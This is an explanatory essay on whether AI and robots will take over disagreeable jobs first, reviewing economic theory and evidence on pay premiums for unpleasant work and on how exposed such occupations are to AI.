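# Will AI Automate Disagreeable Work First, and What Happens to Its Pay?

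## What disagreeable work is, and why it might earn extra pay

Disagreeable work is work that most people would avoid at equal pay because it is dull, dirty, dangerous, exhausting, distressing or looked down on. Examples include emptying bins, gutting chickens and screening violent videos. Since the eighteenth century, economists have argued that employers must pay extra to fill such jobs. Expensive labour also gives employers a reason to buy machines. Together, these claims imply that as artificial intelligence and robots become able to do more paid work, they should take over the disagreeable jobs first.

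The hope that machines will take over disagreeable work is old. In an 1891 passage reproduced on the For Work / Against Work website, Oscar Wilde wanted machines to mine the coal, stoke the steamers, clean the streets and "run messages on wet days". But he noted that whoever owned the machine kept what it produced, so machinery competed with workers when it could have served them. Richards (2026), in *Chinese robotics company Agibot says humanoids could take over 'dangerous' jobs*, reported much the same hope from the British launch of a robot maker. The article also reported the suggestion that humanoid robots might one day teach children, though few people would call teaching disagreeable.

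Wilde wrote about what machines ought to do, while the economic argument is about what employers will find worth paying for. The economic argument fails if employers can hire people cheaply for disagreeable work, or if the machine costs more than the person.

### Dull, dirty, dangerous and low-status

Roboticists often describe the work they hope to take over as "dull, dirty, and dangerous", but they rarely explain the phrase. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, collected 919 peer-reviewed robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that use it. Only 25 of them (2.7%) include a definition of any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) include an example of a specific job. The most common examples were pilot, soldier and farmer. This is an odd list of unwanted work, because plenty of people want to be pilots. Drone research is a likely reason, since it accounted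 for 36% of the citations given for the phrase, more than any other field.

Nakajima and colleagues drew on sociology, anthropology and economics to define dangerous, dull and dirty work. Dangerous work injures people or puts them at risk of harm. Dull work is repetitive and gives workers little say over how they do it. Dirty work carries a taint, which may be physical (garbage, corpses, sewage), social (servile jobs such as chauffeur, or contact with stigmatised people, as in a prison) or moral (debt collection).

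That last definition uses one word for both physical dirt and low status, but the two don't always occur together. Funeral directors and butchers both handle death, yet Americans give funeral directors fairly high prestige and butchers fairly low. Surgeons get blood on their hands, and people don't look down on them. Gloves and a shower deal with physical dirt but don't improve a worker's standing. Researchers measure standing by asking people to rate or rank occupations, and the results correlate only modestly with the education and income of the people in those occupations. Stigma also varies by time and place. It has changed over time for tattooists, and for nurses it differs between North America and Bangladesh.

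Refuse collection is a good test because it seems to qualify on every count. American collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate. The public rates their prestige at 34 on a scale from 0 to 100, above embalmers (25) and below personal care aides (46.5). In US Department of Labor data, 57% of collectors report making repetitive motions continually, and only 39% say they are free to set their own tasks, priorities or goals.

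Yet task variety is one of the things the workers like most about the job. They also enjoy the people on their routes and the company of their crew. An ethnographer who studied New York's sanitation workers found that a private vocabulary, a stock of tricks and unofficial "house rules" held the crews together. Many workers take pride in providing an essential service but feel invisible to the residents who depend on it.

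A machine seldom replaces a whole job at once. A job is made up of separate activities, or *tasks*. A refuse collector inspects the truck, drives it, coordinates with the crew, lifts bins, spots wrongly sorted waste and unloads the truck. Economists use the word *exposure* for the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. If a hydraulic arm can only lift the bins, then by a simple count one task in six is exposed.

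Trucks with such arms exist, and the US occupational safety institute recommends them because they prevent back injuries. But they need only a driver, who sits alone in the cab with a joystick and loses most of the variety and company that came with working in a crew. In its summary of the study, the Robotics and AI Institute, where the researchers work, asked engineers for designs that make jobs safer "without making them terrible in a different way". High exposure in a disagreeable job therefore doesn't guarantee that automation will remove the disagreeable part.

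Some disagreeable work is done outside trucks and factories. Nakajima and colleagues point to content moderation and data labelling, which AI companies need but their customers never see. In these cases, automation creates disagreeable work for people to do.

### Smith's argument

Economists call a feature of a job that workers dislike a *disamenity*, and one they like an *amenity*. The classic account of how the two affect pay is in Book I, Chapter X of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith claimed that the overall advantages and disadvantages of different jobs in the same neighbourhood must be equal or tending towards equality. People would crowd into a plainly better trade until its advantages shrank, and desert a plainly worse one until whoever needed the work done had to offer more. Money wages could therefore differ a great deal between trades that were about equally attractive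 overall.

Smith listed five features of a job that wages make up for, starting with how disagreeable the work is. The others are the cost of learning the trade, irregular employment, the trust placed in the worker and the chance of failing at it. A journeyman tailor earned less than a weaver, whose work was harder, and the weaver earned less than a smith, whose work was dirtier. A blacksmith, though a craftsman, seldom made in twelve hours what a coal miner made in eight. The miner was only a labourer, but he worked underground, in more dirt and danger. Newcastle miners commonly earned about double a common labourer's wage. London's coal-heavers, whose work was almost as filthy and less regular because it depended on when ships came in, could make four times the common wage or more.

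Smith thought disgrace raised pay, just as dirty work did. He called butchery "a brutal and an odious business" and said it was more profitable than most common trades. The public executioner earned more for the amount of work he did than anyone in an ordinary trade. By the same reasoning, people who tried to live by hunting or fishing were poor because these were such pleasant pastimes.

Smith argued that opera singers and dancers earned fortunes partly because their talent was rare and partly because respectable people despised anyone who performed for money. He predicted that if the prejudice ever faded, more people would apply and the pay would quickly fall. The prejudice has faded and star performers are still rich, so rare talent probably explained more of their pay than Smith thought. His reasoning about stigma still holds together, though, because low standing makes a job less attractive,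 and employers may have to pay more to fill it.

Smith noted exceptions in *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, the first part of the same chapter. He observed that soldiers earned less than common labourers, and sailors no more, despite the danger. He thought young men accepted this because they overrate their luck and are drawn to adventure. In his view, danger raised wages only where courage and skill were no help, as in trades known to ruin workers' health. He also limited the rule to occupations that were well known and long established, in their ordinary state, and the worker's main source of income. The last condition excluded Scottish cottagers, who knitted stockings for very little because they already had a house and a garden.

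### Rosen's model

People differ in what work they find disagreeable. Some don't mind heights, and some prefer working at night. Because tastes differ, it isn't obvious whose distaste the employer has to pay for. The modern answer comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen, whose *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* treats the problem as one of assigning workers to jobs. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, works through the simplest case.

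In a simple model, jobs are either clean or dirty, and workers are equally productive in both. They differ only in how much they mind the dirt. Each worker's Z is the extra yearly income that would make the dirty job as good as the clean one for that worker. Dirty jobs pay a premium over clean ones, called the *compensating differential*, which is the same for everybody. Workers take the dirty job if the premium exceeds their Z, and the clean job if it doesn't. The premium settles at the level where the number of people willing to do dirty work equals the number of dirty jobs.

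Suppose workers' distaste for dirty jobs is spread evenly from $0 to $20,000 a year, and 30% of jobs are dirty. Employers can fill those jobs most cheaply with the 30% of workers who mind least, whose distaste ranges from $0 to $6,000. The premium is therefore $6,000, because a lower one would leave jobs empty and a higher one would attract more applicants than there are jobs. The person at the $6,000 mark is the *marginal worker*, who is just willing to take the job at that premium and whose distaste sets the premium for everyone in a dirty job.

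The other workers in dirty jobs have an average distaste of $3,000 but all receive $6,000, so on average they come out $3,000 ahead. Someone who barely notices the dirt gains nearly the full $6,000. Economists call such a gain a *worker rent*, meaning pay above what it would take to keep the worker in the job, after accounting for skill and working conditions. Rents can have other sources, such as a union contract or an employer that shares its profits, but in Rosen's model they come only from differences in taste. If every worker minded the dirt by exactly $10,000, the premium would be $10,000 and nobody would gain.

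The average distaste across the whole workforce in the example is also $10,000, well above the $6,000 premium. The premium can therefore be modest even if most people hate the idea of the job, because the people who hate it most do other work. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, a review of this literature, warns that the marginal worker may differ substantially from the average one, so the premium can be a very misleading measure of how bad the work is. The premium also depends on how many dirty jobs there are to fill, which matters once machines start to take some of them.

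In the model, each employer also chooses whether to keep the workplace dirty and pay the premium or clean it up, for instance by buying cleaner equipment. Employers clean up when doing so costs less per worker than the premium. The 30% of jobs that stay dirty are the ones where cleaning up would cost more than $6,000 per worker per year.

A dust extractor saves the employer the $6,000 premium, while a robot that does the entire job saves the whole wage, including the premium. So if two jobs need equal skill and are equally hard to automate, the dirty one is the better target because automating it saves $6,000 more a year. But the premium is no reason to expect robots to take over a dirty job that pays $46,000 before software takes over a clean one that pays $120,000.

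### What can erase the premium

Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, counts Rosen's model among the cornerstone models of how labour markets determine wages, but notes that estimates of the premium have had persistent credibility problems. Part of the trouble may be that the $6,000 rests on the generous assumptions that workers know what each job is like before they accept it, that they can move freely between jobs, and that there are enough jobs for a person who refuses the dirty one to get the clean one instead of being left without work.

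A worker who doesn't know about a hazard won't ask for extra pay to accept it. Nakajima and colleagues cite estimates that administrative records miss up to 70% of occupational injuries, partly because workers are afraid to report them or can't afford the time off. If official figures are that incomplete, job applicants are unlikely to have better information.

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), disputed the other assumptions. He accepted that Smith's rule mostly held between jobs of about the same grade, filled by the same sort of people, but thought it plainly false as a description of the labour market in general. He wrote that the really exhausting and repulsive jobs were "almost invariably paid the worst of all", because the people who did them had no choice. He also doubted Smith's examples, suggesting that a blacksmith might earn more than a weaver simply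 because the work took more strength.

Low skill can leave workers with no choice of job. Mill thought a copying clerk on the same wage as a bricklayer's labourer was overpaid for the effort, because the clerk's work was less than a tenth as hard and just as easy to learn. But most labourers could not take the clerk's job because it required reading and writing. In the example above, if 30% of workers are qualified only for the dirty jobs, employers can fill all those jobs without attracting anyone from the clean ones, and the premium drops to zero.

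Even where disagreeable work still earns a premium, the low pay for low-skilled work can hide it. A refuse collector might earn $6,000 more than the same person would earn in a warehouse and still earn far less than an accountant. Rosen expected bad conditions and low pay to go together across the economy, because people who can command high pay give up some of it for pleasanter work. Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012) quotes him calling this "the fundamental reason why low paying jobs tend to be the 'worst' jobs". In the United States in 2014, according to Mas, benefits made up more than twice as large a share of total compensation for workers at the 80th percentile of wages as for those at the 20th. An employer considering a robot looks at the worker's total cost, which is low for a good deal of disagreeable work.

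Poverty lowers the premium more directly, because the model measures distaste in dollars. People who are short of rent money will accept unpleasant work for a small raise. If hardship halved everyone's Z, so that distaste ran from $0 to $10,000, the premium in the example would fall from $6,000 to $3,000 with no change in the work. Robinson (1988) applied Mill's point to hazardous jobs, arguing that disadvantaged workers accept less extra pay for each unit of danger and hold more than their share of dangerous jobs. Prejudice can further limit the jobs open to people. Nakajima and colleagues note that waste collectors in India are more likely to come from the lowest caste.

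People also become less willing to do disagreeable work as they get richer. American night work fell sharply between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. In a study Mas describes, Daniel Hamermesh attributed the decline to rising incomes, which meant more people could afford to sleep at night.

*Monopsony* is an employer's power to set pay below what a worker produces, because it is hard for the worker to leave. A collector might dislike the job enough to want an extra $5,000 a year for doing it, while the nearest alternative would add $6,000 a year in commuting costs. The employer can then pay no premium and still keep the collector. Monopsony that held down pay equally in clean and dirty jobs might leave the pay gap between them unchanged, provided workers could still switch between them. The gap closes when workers can't switch, or when employers with dirty jobs have more of this power.

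These frictions also mean that firms with worse conditions may not pay more. In Rosen's market, a worker can't gain by changing employer, so any firm with worse conditions must pay more. When finding a job takes time and luck, some firms offer both better pay and better conditions, and Mas reports that both tend to improve together as workers move up to these firms. Lang and Majumdar similarly concluded from theory that a labour market with frictions need not produce compensating differentials at all.

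Unemployment can push the premium below zero. Any wage bargain depends on the worker's *outside option*, meaning what he or she would get by leaving or refusing the job, whether that is another job, benefits or income from property. Rosen's workers can always take a clean job instead. Suppose that clean jobs pay $40,000 but none are available, and that a jobless person gets benefits worth $25,000. Leaving aside the value of free time, someone with a distaste of $10,000 will now accept the dirty job at anything over $35,000, which is $5,000 less than the clean job pays. This result holds only if something, perhaps a union contract, keeps competition among applicants from lowering the clean wage as well.

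Mill had likewise written that when people could not be sure of finding work, the most revolting jobs went to those every other employer had turned away, who took whatever they could get. He thought that if there were ever fewer workers than jobs, nobody would do generally disliked work unless it paid more than ordinary wages.

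## Whether unpleasant jobs are in fact paid more

Smith held that disagreeable work earns extra pay, and Mill replied that the most repulsive jobs usually pay worst. Comparing wages across occupations can't show who is right, because a miner and a clerk differ in much more than how dirty their work is. The extra pay is the difference between what a miner earns and what the same person would earn in a clean job, and nobody observes that second wage.

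The usual substitute is a *hedonic wage study*, a statistical estimate of how pay varies with job features among otherwise similar workers. The researcher collects data on pay, on working conditions, and on traits such as age, schooling and region, and then fits an equation like this one:

log(wage) = a + b × (disamenity) + c × (worker's traits) + error

If b is 0.05 for night work, night workers earn about 5% more than day workers with the same traits. Smith's theory predicts a positive b for any job feature that workers dislike.

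In practice b is often close to zero or negative. Bell's *Pricing Job Amenities* reproduces typical results from a 2017 study by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais. After allowing for hours, education, age and several other traits, they found that Americans who could vary their starting and finishing times earned about 6.5% more than those who couldn't, and that people with irregular schedules earned about 7% less than those with regular ones. Mas and Pallais didn't believe this meant that employers have to pay people extra to accept flexible hours, because job applicants in their own experiment had shown the opposite preferences.

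### Why the estimates go wrong

The best-known problem with comparing pay across jobs is that workers differ in ability. In a hypothetical group of 200 workers, half could earn $40,000 in a clean job and half could earn $80,000, and anyone who takes a dirty job gets an extra $6,000. The high earners are more willing to give up that extra pay for pleasant work, so only 10 of them take dirty jobs, compared with 50 of the low earners. The 60 people in dirty jobs then earn about $52,700 on average, and the 140 in clean jobs about $65,700. A researcher who couldn't observe ability would report that dirty work pays about $13,000 less, even though everyone who does it earns $6,000 more than they would in a clean job.

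Controlling for education helps only a little, because education is a rough measure of ability and the same sorting happens among graduates. From about 1980, some researchers tried to solve this problem by following the same people from job to job. A worker has the same ability in both jobs, so ability shouldn't explain why their pay changes when their conditions do. Lavetti says this method reduced the bias from ability but drew attention to other biases, including those that arise from how people come to change jobs.

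Suppose a man earns $46,000 in a dirty job, then happens to find a clean job at $48,000 with a firm that pays everyone $8,000 above the going rate. A researcher following him sees his pay rise by $2,000 when he leaves dirty work, and concludes that clean work pays better. But a dirty job at the new firm pays $54,000, which is still $6,000 more than the clean one.

*Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility* (Lavetti and Schmutte, 2018) found this problem when estimating how pay varied with the risk of death at work, using records of all formal-sector jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010. Following workers between jobs should have improved the estimates, but it pushed them further below the true premium. Controlling for everything fixed about a person leaves only job changes to learn from, and many job changes are moves to a better employer. Lavetti and Schmutte corrected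 for this by adjusting for each establishment's general level of pay, which in the example above would mean comparing $54,000 with $48,000.

Unmeasured skill can also bias estimates upwards. Some people are unusually good at staying safe, and they may both choose dangerous jobs and earn more in them. *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life* reports evidence of this from five waves of data on the same workers, in which ignoring differences between individuals made the premium for risk of death look too large. So a researcher can't assume that the true premium is bigger than the estimate.

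Another possible reason the studies find no premium is that employers don't pay one. In *The pervasive absence of compensating differentials*, Bonhomme and Jolivet (2009) studied five job features other than pay, including the type of work and job security, in eight European countries. From a model of how people move between jobs, they inferred that workers cared a lot about these features, especially security, but that these preferences produced no significant differences in pay. In a 2005 version of the paper, they attributed this to the difficulty of changing jobs, which lets an employer keep workers without paying them extra for insecurity.

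Bell thinks that ordinary survey data contain the trade-off but that researchers have looked for it the wrong way. He uses education as a rough indicator of how good a worker's job options are. Suppose that each extra $1,000 of pay goes with 0.1 more years of schooling among people in equally safe jobs, and that a safe job goes with half a year more schooling among people on equal pay. A safe job then indicates good options as strongly as an extra $5,000 of pay does, so a worker whose options are fixed gives up $5,000 of pay for a safe job. More generally, if a regression of schooling on pay and an amenity such as safety gives coefficients π_w and π_z, the effect of the amenity on pay is −π_z/π_w.

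When Bell applied this method to Mas and Pallais's data, the sign reversed for five of the six work arrangements. The estimates now showed workers giving up pay for flexible hours and home working, and earning a premium for irregular schedules. The signs of these estimates are more believable than their sizes. One estimate implies that people who do any work from home accept an 81% cut in weekly pay, and the regression doesn't adjust for hours worked.

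There has also been a dispute over what Bell's method assumes. An early version of the review by Mas said the method requires that productivity have no effect on what workers prefer. Bell (2026), in *A Clarification Regarding NBER Working Paper 33643*, replied that it does not require this, and noted that later versions of the review had dropped the passage. The method does require that, among people with equally good options, education does not affect how they divide their compensation between pay and conditions. That is still a strong assumption. If going to college makes people dislike dirty work, as well as helping them avoid it, the method will overstate how much pay workers give up for clean work.

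The findings of Bell and of Bonhomme and Jolivet could both be right. Bell asks what one worker has to give up to get better conditions from a fixed set of options, while Bonhomme and Jolivet look at pay in the jobs people actually hold. If some workers have far better options than others, every worker can face a trade-off between pay and conditions while the worst jobs still pay the least.

### The price of a risk of death

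Economists have studied the extra pay for deadly work especially closely, because governments use it to judge whether safety rules are worth their cost. They express it as the *value of a statistical life*, which is the extra pay for a small risk of death divided by that risk. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year for $1,000, they receive $10 million in total and there is one extra death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure adds up what many people accept for small risks, so it does not measure what one person would accept for certain death.

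Turned round, the definition gives the premium for any job:

premium = value of a statistical life × yearly risk of death

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 3.5 deaths per 100,000 full-time-equivalent workers in 2023. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for the same year. Multiplying the two gives a premium of $462 a year for the average job, or about 23 cents an hour. Logging workers died at a rate of 98.9 per 100,000, so the same calculation gives them a premium of $13,055 a year, or about $6.50 an hour.

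These figures are predictions of what workers would earn if they all traded money for risk at the official rate. Loggers may well accept less, since people who are more bothered by the danger tend to choose other work. Mas also warns that a price estimated at one level of an amenity may not hold at another, which matters here because a logger's risk is 28 times the average. The value of a statistical life is also uncertain. *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life* estimates it at $5.3 million to $6.7 million in its simpler model, in the prices of an earlier period, which would make a logger's premium about $5,200 to $6,600.

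Part of the uncertainty comes from the risk figures. Deaths at work are rare, so a researcher who assigns each worker the average risk for an industry will often be wrong. Such errors usually make the link between risk and pay look weaker than it is, and the same paper found that better measures of risk raised the estimate. *The Value of a Statistical Life*, a later study that also followed workers over time, tried to address this and several other statistical problems at once because published estimates differed so widely.

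Some economists doubt that the premium exists. Conversable Economist's *Do Riskier Jobs Get Correspondingly Higher Pay* (2021) summarises an essay by Peter Dorman and Les Boden, who argue that there is little persuasive evidence of extra pay for hazardous work. More than 5,000 Americans died of work injuries in 2018, and in Dorman and Boden's view most people who take such risks get no extra pay for them. The Brazilian results weaken this argument somewhat by showing how easily a standard method can miss a premium, but they don't show that American loggers receive $13,000.

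### Asking workers to choose

Researchers can also ask workers which of two jobs they would take, instead of relying on observed wages. This measures *willingness to pay*, the pay a worker would give up to gain an amenity or avoid a disamenity.

The broadest American study of this kind is *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, by Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023). They showed each of 1,815 workers ten pairs of imaginary jobs. For eight of the pairs, they started from the worker's current job, changed two of its features at random, and set the pay for each version at random within 25% of the current wage. They told the workers to assume the jobs were otherwise identical.

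The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave each feature in their choices. If δ is the weight on the logarithm of the wage and β is the weight on the feature, a worker would give up a share of pay equal to 1 − e^(−β/δ) to get that feature.

| Change in the job | Share of pay workers would give up |
|---|---|
| No paid leave to 20 days | 23.0% |
| No paid leave to 10 days | 16.4% |
| Heavy physical activity to moderate activity | 14.9% |
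| Heavy physical activity to mostly sitting | 12.0% |
| Fixed schedule to setting one's own | 9.0% |
| Team judged as a group to working alone | 8.4% |
| No useful training to training | 5.1% |
| Fast pace to relaxed pace | 4.4% |
| No home working to the option of it | 4.1% |
| Occasional to frequent chances to help the community | 3.9% |
| Closely defined tasks to independence | 3.8% |

Maestas and colleagues added up the best value for each feature and concluded that moving from the worst conditions to the best was worth as much as a 56% pay rise. Nobody in the study faced that choice, because only two features changed at a time. By their formula, 56% is also the pay *cut* a worker would accept to move from the worst job to the best. The same worker would need a rise of about 128% to return to the worst job.

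Heavy physical work is the item on the list closest to disagreeable work, and people differ widely in how much they mind it. Women would give up 15.3% of their pay to sit instead, men 9.2%, and workers aged 62 and over 24%. People who sat all day would give up 16%, while people who already did intense physical work placed no detectable value on sitting.

That last difference affects the size of the premium, which depends on how much the marginal worker dislikes the work. About a fifth of American workers do intense physical work, so employers can fill these jobs without attracting people with an average dislike of it. Manual workers may also have got used to the work or been tough to begin with. Either way, employers can keep them with a smaller premium than the 12% average suggests.

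There is some evidence that people meant what they said. In a follow-up three years later, workers who had kept a good feature of their job had valued it more at the start than those who had since lost it. Among workers who initially lacked a feature, the answers didn't clearly predict who would gain it, though the groups were small. In Mas and Pallais's experiment, real applicants for call-centre jobs would give up 8% of pay to work from home. That is about double the figure in the table, though call-centre applicants may be unusual.

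A newer objection is that people read more into a job offer than it states. Adrjan, Balgova and colleagues (2026), in *Job Ads as Signals*, tested this with German workers by including in job offers a public transport pass that anyone could buy at a known price. If people were judging the pass alone, none should have valued it above that price. Many valued it at more than twice the price, even when they used public transport themselves. The pass apparently made them think better of the employer. The study also found that people take high pay as a sign of other things, such as stress. If higher pay makes workers suspect that a job is worse in other ways, they will seem to care less about money than they do, and everything else will look more valuable than it is. The percentages in the table could therefore be too high, even though respondents were told to assume that all else was equal.

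Maestas and colleagues also ran an ordinary hedonic regression on the same workers. Many job features had the wrong sign, although all of them had the expected sign in the choice experiments.

They then added the value of each worker's conditions to that worker's wage. This made workers look less equal, whereas it should have made them look more equal if bad conditions reliably earned extra pay. The ratio of pay in the middle of the distribution to pay at the 10th percentile rose by about 10%, and the ratio of the 90th percentile to the middle rose by about 6%. College graduates' lead over other workers grew from 70% to 85%. Only 6% of graduates did intense physical work, compared with 28% of everyone else. These calculations use the average value people place on conditions, so they measure inequality in job quality and can't show what employers would save by improving conditions.

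### Whether better-paying firms have worse conditions

Two recent European surveys asked workers to judge whole jobs or firms, and their results seem at first to conflict. *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities* (Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose, 2025) surveyed 20,000 Danes who had recently changed jobs and asked what pay they would need to return to their old job. Someone who now earns $50,000 and would want $53,000 to return values the new job's conditions at $3,000 a year more than the old job's. On average, a move to a job with 10% higher pay came with conditions worth 5% less.

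That looks like half the trade-off Smith's theory predicts, but only 0.7 of those five percentage points came from differences between firms that applied to all their workers. The rest came from *match effects*, the value of a particular job to a particular worker, such as a short commute or a task that person enjoys. Match effects can create a trade-off without any employer paying extra for bad conditions. People rarely move to a job that is worse in every way, so those who take a pay cut have mostly found a job that suits them, and those who accept a poor fit have mostly had a rise.

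According to Chicago Booth Review's *Money Versus Perks* (2025), jobs at high-paying Danish firms were less physical than those at other firms and came with better perks and more flexibility. But they were more stressful and less secure, and their workers were less likely to feel that they were doing society any good. These are not the bad conditions that Smith had in mind. If these firms pay a premium for anything, it is for stress and insecurity.

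*Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities* (2025), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, ranks eighteen industries by the value of their working conditions. Education is first and hotels and restaurants are last. Waste and water management is fourteenth, above shops and transport. Humlum told Chicago Booth Review that some industries combine poor conditions with low pay, although the opposite pattern is more common across the labour market.

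Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Firm Pay, Amenities, and Inequality*, asked workers in Germany to rank imaginary offers, with pay set at random, from real firms they would consider joining. Firms that paid more also tended to have conditions that workers valued more, but this relationship nearly disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to firms with more employees. Inequality between firms, measured by variance, was about 20% greater when they counted conditions as well as pay. Sockin (2021), in *Show Me the Amenity*, used US workers' descriptions of their jobs to measure fifty amenities and also concluded that higher-paying firms offered better ones.

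The difference may be partly because the Danes were judging jobs they had done, while the Germans were judging firms from outside, where perks are easier to see than stress. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sockin relied on people describing their own jobs and still found better amenities at firms that paid more.

The two surveys' results differ less than they seem to. The Danish survey found a very small firm-wide premium for poor conditions, and the German one found none. Caldwell and colleagues also found that workers differ widely in how they value the same firm, which is consistent with the large match effects found in Denmark. Neither survey rules out a premium for unpleasant jobs within a firm. A hospital might pay its cleaners more than its porters because cleaning is fouler work, without paying more than other hospitals overall.

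### Low status

There is very little evidence for or against Smith's claim that disgrace raises pay. Maestas and colleagues didn't ask how much workers value a job's standing. The closest item on their list was the chance to help the community, but plenty of useful work, such as refuse collection, has low standing. The Danish survey measured how respected people felt at work, and Mas reports that dignity and the absence of a hostile climate matter a great deal to workers. But respect at work comes mostly from managers and colleagues, and employers can improve it fairly cheaply, while they can do little about what strangers think of embalmers.

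Ordinary wage data probably won't settle whether employers pay extra for low-status work. People may look down on a job partly because it pays badly, so low status could appear to reduce pay even if employers had to pay extra for it. A better test would be to compare pay before and after an occupation's reputation changed while the work stayed the same. Tattooing might be suitable, if good enough records of tattooists' past earnings exist.

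### How large the premium is, and who misses out

The evidence fits a premium of between nothing and 12% of pay for heavy physical work, or at most $4,800 a year in a job that pays $40,000. The upper figure assumes that employers have to satisfy the average worker, which they don't. The premium for fatal risk is a few hundred dollars in an ordinary job and may run to thousands in the most dangerous ones. Irregular hours and stress probably earn a premium too, but Bell's figures vary too much to give an estimate for irregular hours, and the Danish study doesn't estimate the premium for stress separately. Dull work may earn a little, because Bell reports in Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* that Americans give up pay for jobs that let them make more decisions, as they do for safer ones. There is no reliable estimate for distressing or stigmatised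 work.

Men seem to receive more of these premiums than women. Among the Danish job movers, a 10% rise in pay came with conditions that were 7% worse for men and 4% worse for women. Bell estimates that differences in conditions account for up to two-thirds of the American gender pay gap, and Morchio and Moser (2024), in *The Gender Pay Gap*, attribute half of the Brazilian gap to them. Some of this reflects preference, since American women would give up considerably more pay than men to avoid heavy work. But Bell points out that many women need predictable hours because they look after children or elderly relatives, so they have little choice about giving up the pay.

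Extra pay for unpleasant work is most likely to be missing where workers have few alternatives. Bender and Mridha expect this in places with high unemployment. In the United States, Bell found that working conditions explained little of the pay gap between Black and white workers, or between people from poorer and richer families. Most of those gaps came from unequal access to well-paid jobs of any kind.

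## Which disagreeable jobs current AI and robots can do

An employer can save the extra pay for disagreeable work only if a machine can do the job. The first industrial robots could do some of the worst factory jobs, which exposed workers to burns or fumes. In 1961, General Motors put a mechanical arm called the Unimate to work in New Jersey, lifting hot castings out of a die-casting machine. By the end of the decade it had Unimates spot-welding car bodies in Ohio. In Norway, a wheelbarrow manufacturer called Trallfa built a robot to spray-paint its barrows, and later sold painting robots to other firms. Trallfa built its robot during a labour shortage, as the theory predicts.

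These jobs were also unusually predictable. The early arms couldn't see and moved through a stored series of positions. A Unimate could unload a die-casting machine because every casting came out in the same place, but it couldn't have collected dustbins from a street, where their positions vary.

### Robots, software and AI reach different work

Office software took over predictable work of another kind, such as adding up payrolls, filing records and retyping letters. Much of this work was dull, but it was clean and safe. The economist Michael Webb, who measures how exposed jobs are to a technology by comparing the text of patents with job descriptions, writes that "robots perform 'muscle' tasks and software performs routine information processing". He describes AI as detecting patterns, making judgements and optimising.

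In *How digital technology affects working conditions in globally fragmented production chains*, Parteka, Wolszczak-Derlacz and Nikulin (2023) applied Webb's scores to more than 9 million workers in 22 European countries, using data from 2014 and 2015. Compared with otherwise similar workers, those in occupations more exposed to robots or software had worse working conditions, while those in occupations more exposed to AI had better conditions.

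The AI result is weaker than it looks, because the study measures conditions by multiplying each worker's hourly wage by a job-quality rating for the occupation, so a well-paid job in an unpleasant place can score well. When Parteka and colleagues compared occupations on job quality alone, without any controls, those more exposed to AI had poorer physical surroundings and more intense work, but also more skilled work, more discretion and better prospects. Webb's scores predate modern chatbots and rank chemical engineers as highly exposed, so they cover a broader and older set of technologies than language models.

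Adding computers to a job doesn't necessarily make it less gruelling. A warehouse picker with a handheld scanner, for example, still has to lift boxes. Social Europe's *Digitalisation and job quality* reports that workers with low or moderate exposure to digital technology face more physical risks than workers with none. Only people whose work depends heavily on computers face less noise, fewer chemicals and less heavy lifting.

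Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, drew a similar division between robots and AI by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, classify 19,200 work tasks. Fan asked separately whether industrial robots and other machines could do each task, and whether a general AI model could. The answer was yes for about a third of tasks in each case. The tasks suited to robots and other machines were concentrated in manual occupations, and those suited to AI in occupations that rely on thinking. GPT-4o's answers about its own abilities may be inaccurate, but studies based on patents find much the same split.

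### Worse conditions, less exposure

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous? Working Conditions and the Limits of Occupational AI Exposure* (Yu, 2026) directly tests whether AI reaches disagreeable jobs. It covers 754 US occupations with about 130 million jobs, 92% of the national total in the employment data.

Yu took 21 ratings of working conditions from a US Department of Labor database and grouped them under the three words that roboticists like to use:

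- **Dangerous:** eight ratings, including radiation, infection, heights, hazardous equipment and the need for protective gear.
- **Dirty:** eight ratings, including outdoor work, noise, extreme temperatures, contaminants and cramped spaces.
- **Dull:** five ratings, covering repetitive motions, repeated tasks, a pace set by equipment, little freedom to make decisions and little say over tasks and priorities.

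The three groups count equally towards an overall condition score, on which a higher number means worse conditions.

Yu compared this score with two measures of exposure. In the first, a task gets full marks if a language model could at least double the speed of doing it, and half marks if the model would need extra software to do so. The second, called AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), dates from 2021 and links applications of AI to the abilities that each occupation requires. The table shows how many standard deviations the condition score changes when exposure rises by one standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals where Yu reports them.

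| Comparison | Language-model exposure | AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| Across all occupations | −0.67 | −0.79 |
| Within the same broad family of occupations | −0.35 (−0.47 to −0.23) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| Also holding physical demands, preparation and wages fixed | −0.10 (−0.21 to 0.02) | −0.19 (−0.32 to −0.05) |

On both measures, occupations more exposed to AI have better conditions. If the condition scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.35 would move an occupation from the middle of the ranking to about the 36th percentile, and a fall of 0.53 to about the 30th. Giving more weight to occupations with more workers makes both falls somewhat smaller, but the changes are still clearly negative.

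Physical work explains most of the relationship between language-model exposure and working conditions. When Yu added a score for climbing, kneeling, bending and standing, the coefficient shrank from −0.34 to −0.09 among the 736 occupations with complete data. Adding pay and the education, training and experience a job requires then made almost no difference. A language model can't climb or kneel, and jobs that involve a lot of either also tend to be noisy, dirty or dangerous. Among jobs with similar physical demands, pay and entry requirements, language-model exposure has no clear link to conditions, though a weaker link remains for AIOE.

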